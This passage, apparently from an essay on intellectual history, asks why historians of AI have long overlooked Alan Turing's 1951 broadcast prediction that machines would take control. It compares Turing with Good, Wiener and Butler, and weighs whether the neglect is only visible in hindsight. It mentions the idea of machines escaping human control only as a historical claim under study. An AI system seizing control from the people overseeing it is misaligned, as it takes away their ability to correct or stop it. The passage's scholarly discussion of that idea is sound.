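Good also discouraged people from looking further back. In a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he writes that it is "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", although Turing, his old colleague, had made a very similar point on the BBC. Good's wording allows for earlier examples, and he attaches three references to the sentence about our being left far behind, so someone should check whether Turing is among them. If he is not, then Good either did not know about the talks or did not think of them, and it would be hard to blame historians for following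 him.

Norbert Wiener is a weaker candidate because no account in the table credits him with the takeover idea, although he was arguably the best-known person to warn about computers. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that we might not be able to intervene in a fast machine's actions in time, so we had better be sure that its purpose is one we really want. Nilsson does not name him in the passage on superhuman machines. Jones singles him out only in the 2016 article, and for his warning about unemployment.

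Butler had the idea before Turing, and Turing said so, so Dyson was right to credit Butler. The idea was also widely known by the time Turing used it. The post from Oxford University Press quotes newspapers of the late 1940s and early 1950s that warned of "the controlled monster" becoming "the monster in control", and of people falling victim to the products of their own brains. A historian who knew this might well have thought that Turing deserved no special credit for repeating it. But Turing was unusual in repeating it as someone who designed computers and was trying to make them think, at a time when colleagues such as Newman and Darwin were reassuring the public.

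Crediting others may also be a result of the neglect rather than a cause of it. An author who has never read the talks can only credit the people he has read, which is probably what happened with Nilsson. This cannot explain the omission by Hodges, who had studied the broadcast and lists both talks on the web page where he credits others. He must not have thought of the takeover passages as an early contribution to the debate about superintelligence, though that mostly describes the omission and does little to explain it.

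### Whether the neglect is only visible in hindsight

Turing's sentence about machines taking control may seem especially quotable only to people who are already worried about artificial intelligence. A reader in 1959 or 1979 may have seen it as a flourish at the end of a talk about teaching machines. If so, authors were not at fault for leaving it out, because it was a minor remark that only later became important.

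The timing of the later commentary supports this. Proudfoot, writing in 2015, mentions Elon Musk's gift of $10 million a few months earlier to the Future of Life Institute, which studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Oxford University Press post opens with a film about killer drones that the institute released in November 2017. Gonçalves, writing in 2023, remarks that Copeland gave the passages "very short shrift" when artificial intelligence was much less in the news.

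Butler has had the same kind of revival. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, which summarises a news report, says that his letter "Darwin among the Machines" resurfaced online after Peter Wildeford, who works at an AI policy institute, drew attention to it. The letter had been in print since 1863, and interest in it revived because people now had a use for it.

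The forum post *Nils Nilsson's AI History* shows the change under way. It describes a search of Nilsson's book for this very subject, but does not address what Turing had said about it.

Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, however. Trethowan was alarmed in 1949, and newspapers wrote of a monster in control, so people found the subject worrying long before the twenty-first century. Turing put the prediction near the end of both talks, where speakers usually put what they want people to remember. He also told his listeners that the danger could give them anxiety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only later readers thought it mattered.

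We can also judge each author by what that author cared about at the time. Nilsson devoted several pages to machines more intelligent than people and traced the idea back to 1965, so Turing's 1951 statement was relevant by his own standards. Jones wanted to report where the speakers thought their work might lead. Both therefore left out something relevant to their own aims, regardless of whether anyone has worried about artificial intelligence since. We cannot yet say the same of McCorduck or Crevier. If a book about the achievements of 1956 to 1993 simply doesn't mention the prediction, that might seem a fault only to a modern reader.

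Lack of hindsight cannot fully explain the omissions, because the passages are still not central to Turing scholarship. In his 2025 article, Gonçalves quotes the May 1951 broadcast at some length for its remark that arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result would be "a gross form of cheating", which he uses to show that Turing would have disqualified programs such as ELIZA from the imitation game. He also calls the Turing test "an early warning" and writes that Turing warned of what is now happening to intelligence, but he is discussing workers losing their livelihoods to machines. He does not mention the prediction that machines would take control, although he had quoted it in full two years earlier.

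The occasion helps explain the choice. Gonçalves was answering criticisms of the Turing test, most recently at a Royal Society event for the test's 75th anniversary, and his article grew out of a Cambridge conference session on its legacy. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) finds in Turing's 1948 report a chess version of the game, in which the human player may come to resemble the machine. Both works look beyond the 1950 paper to understand the test better.
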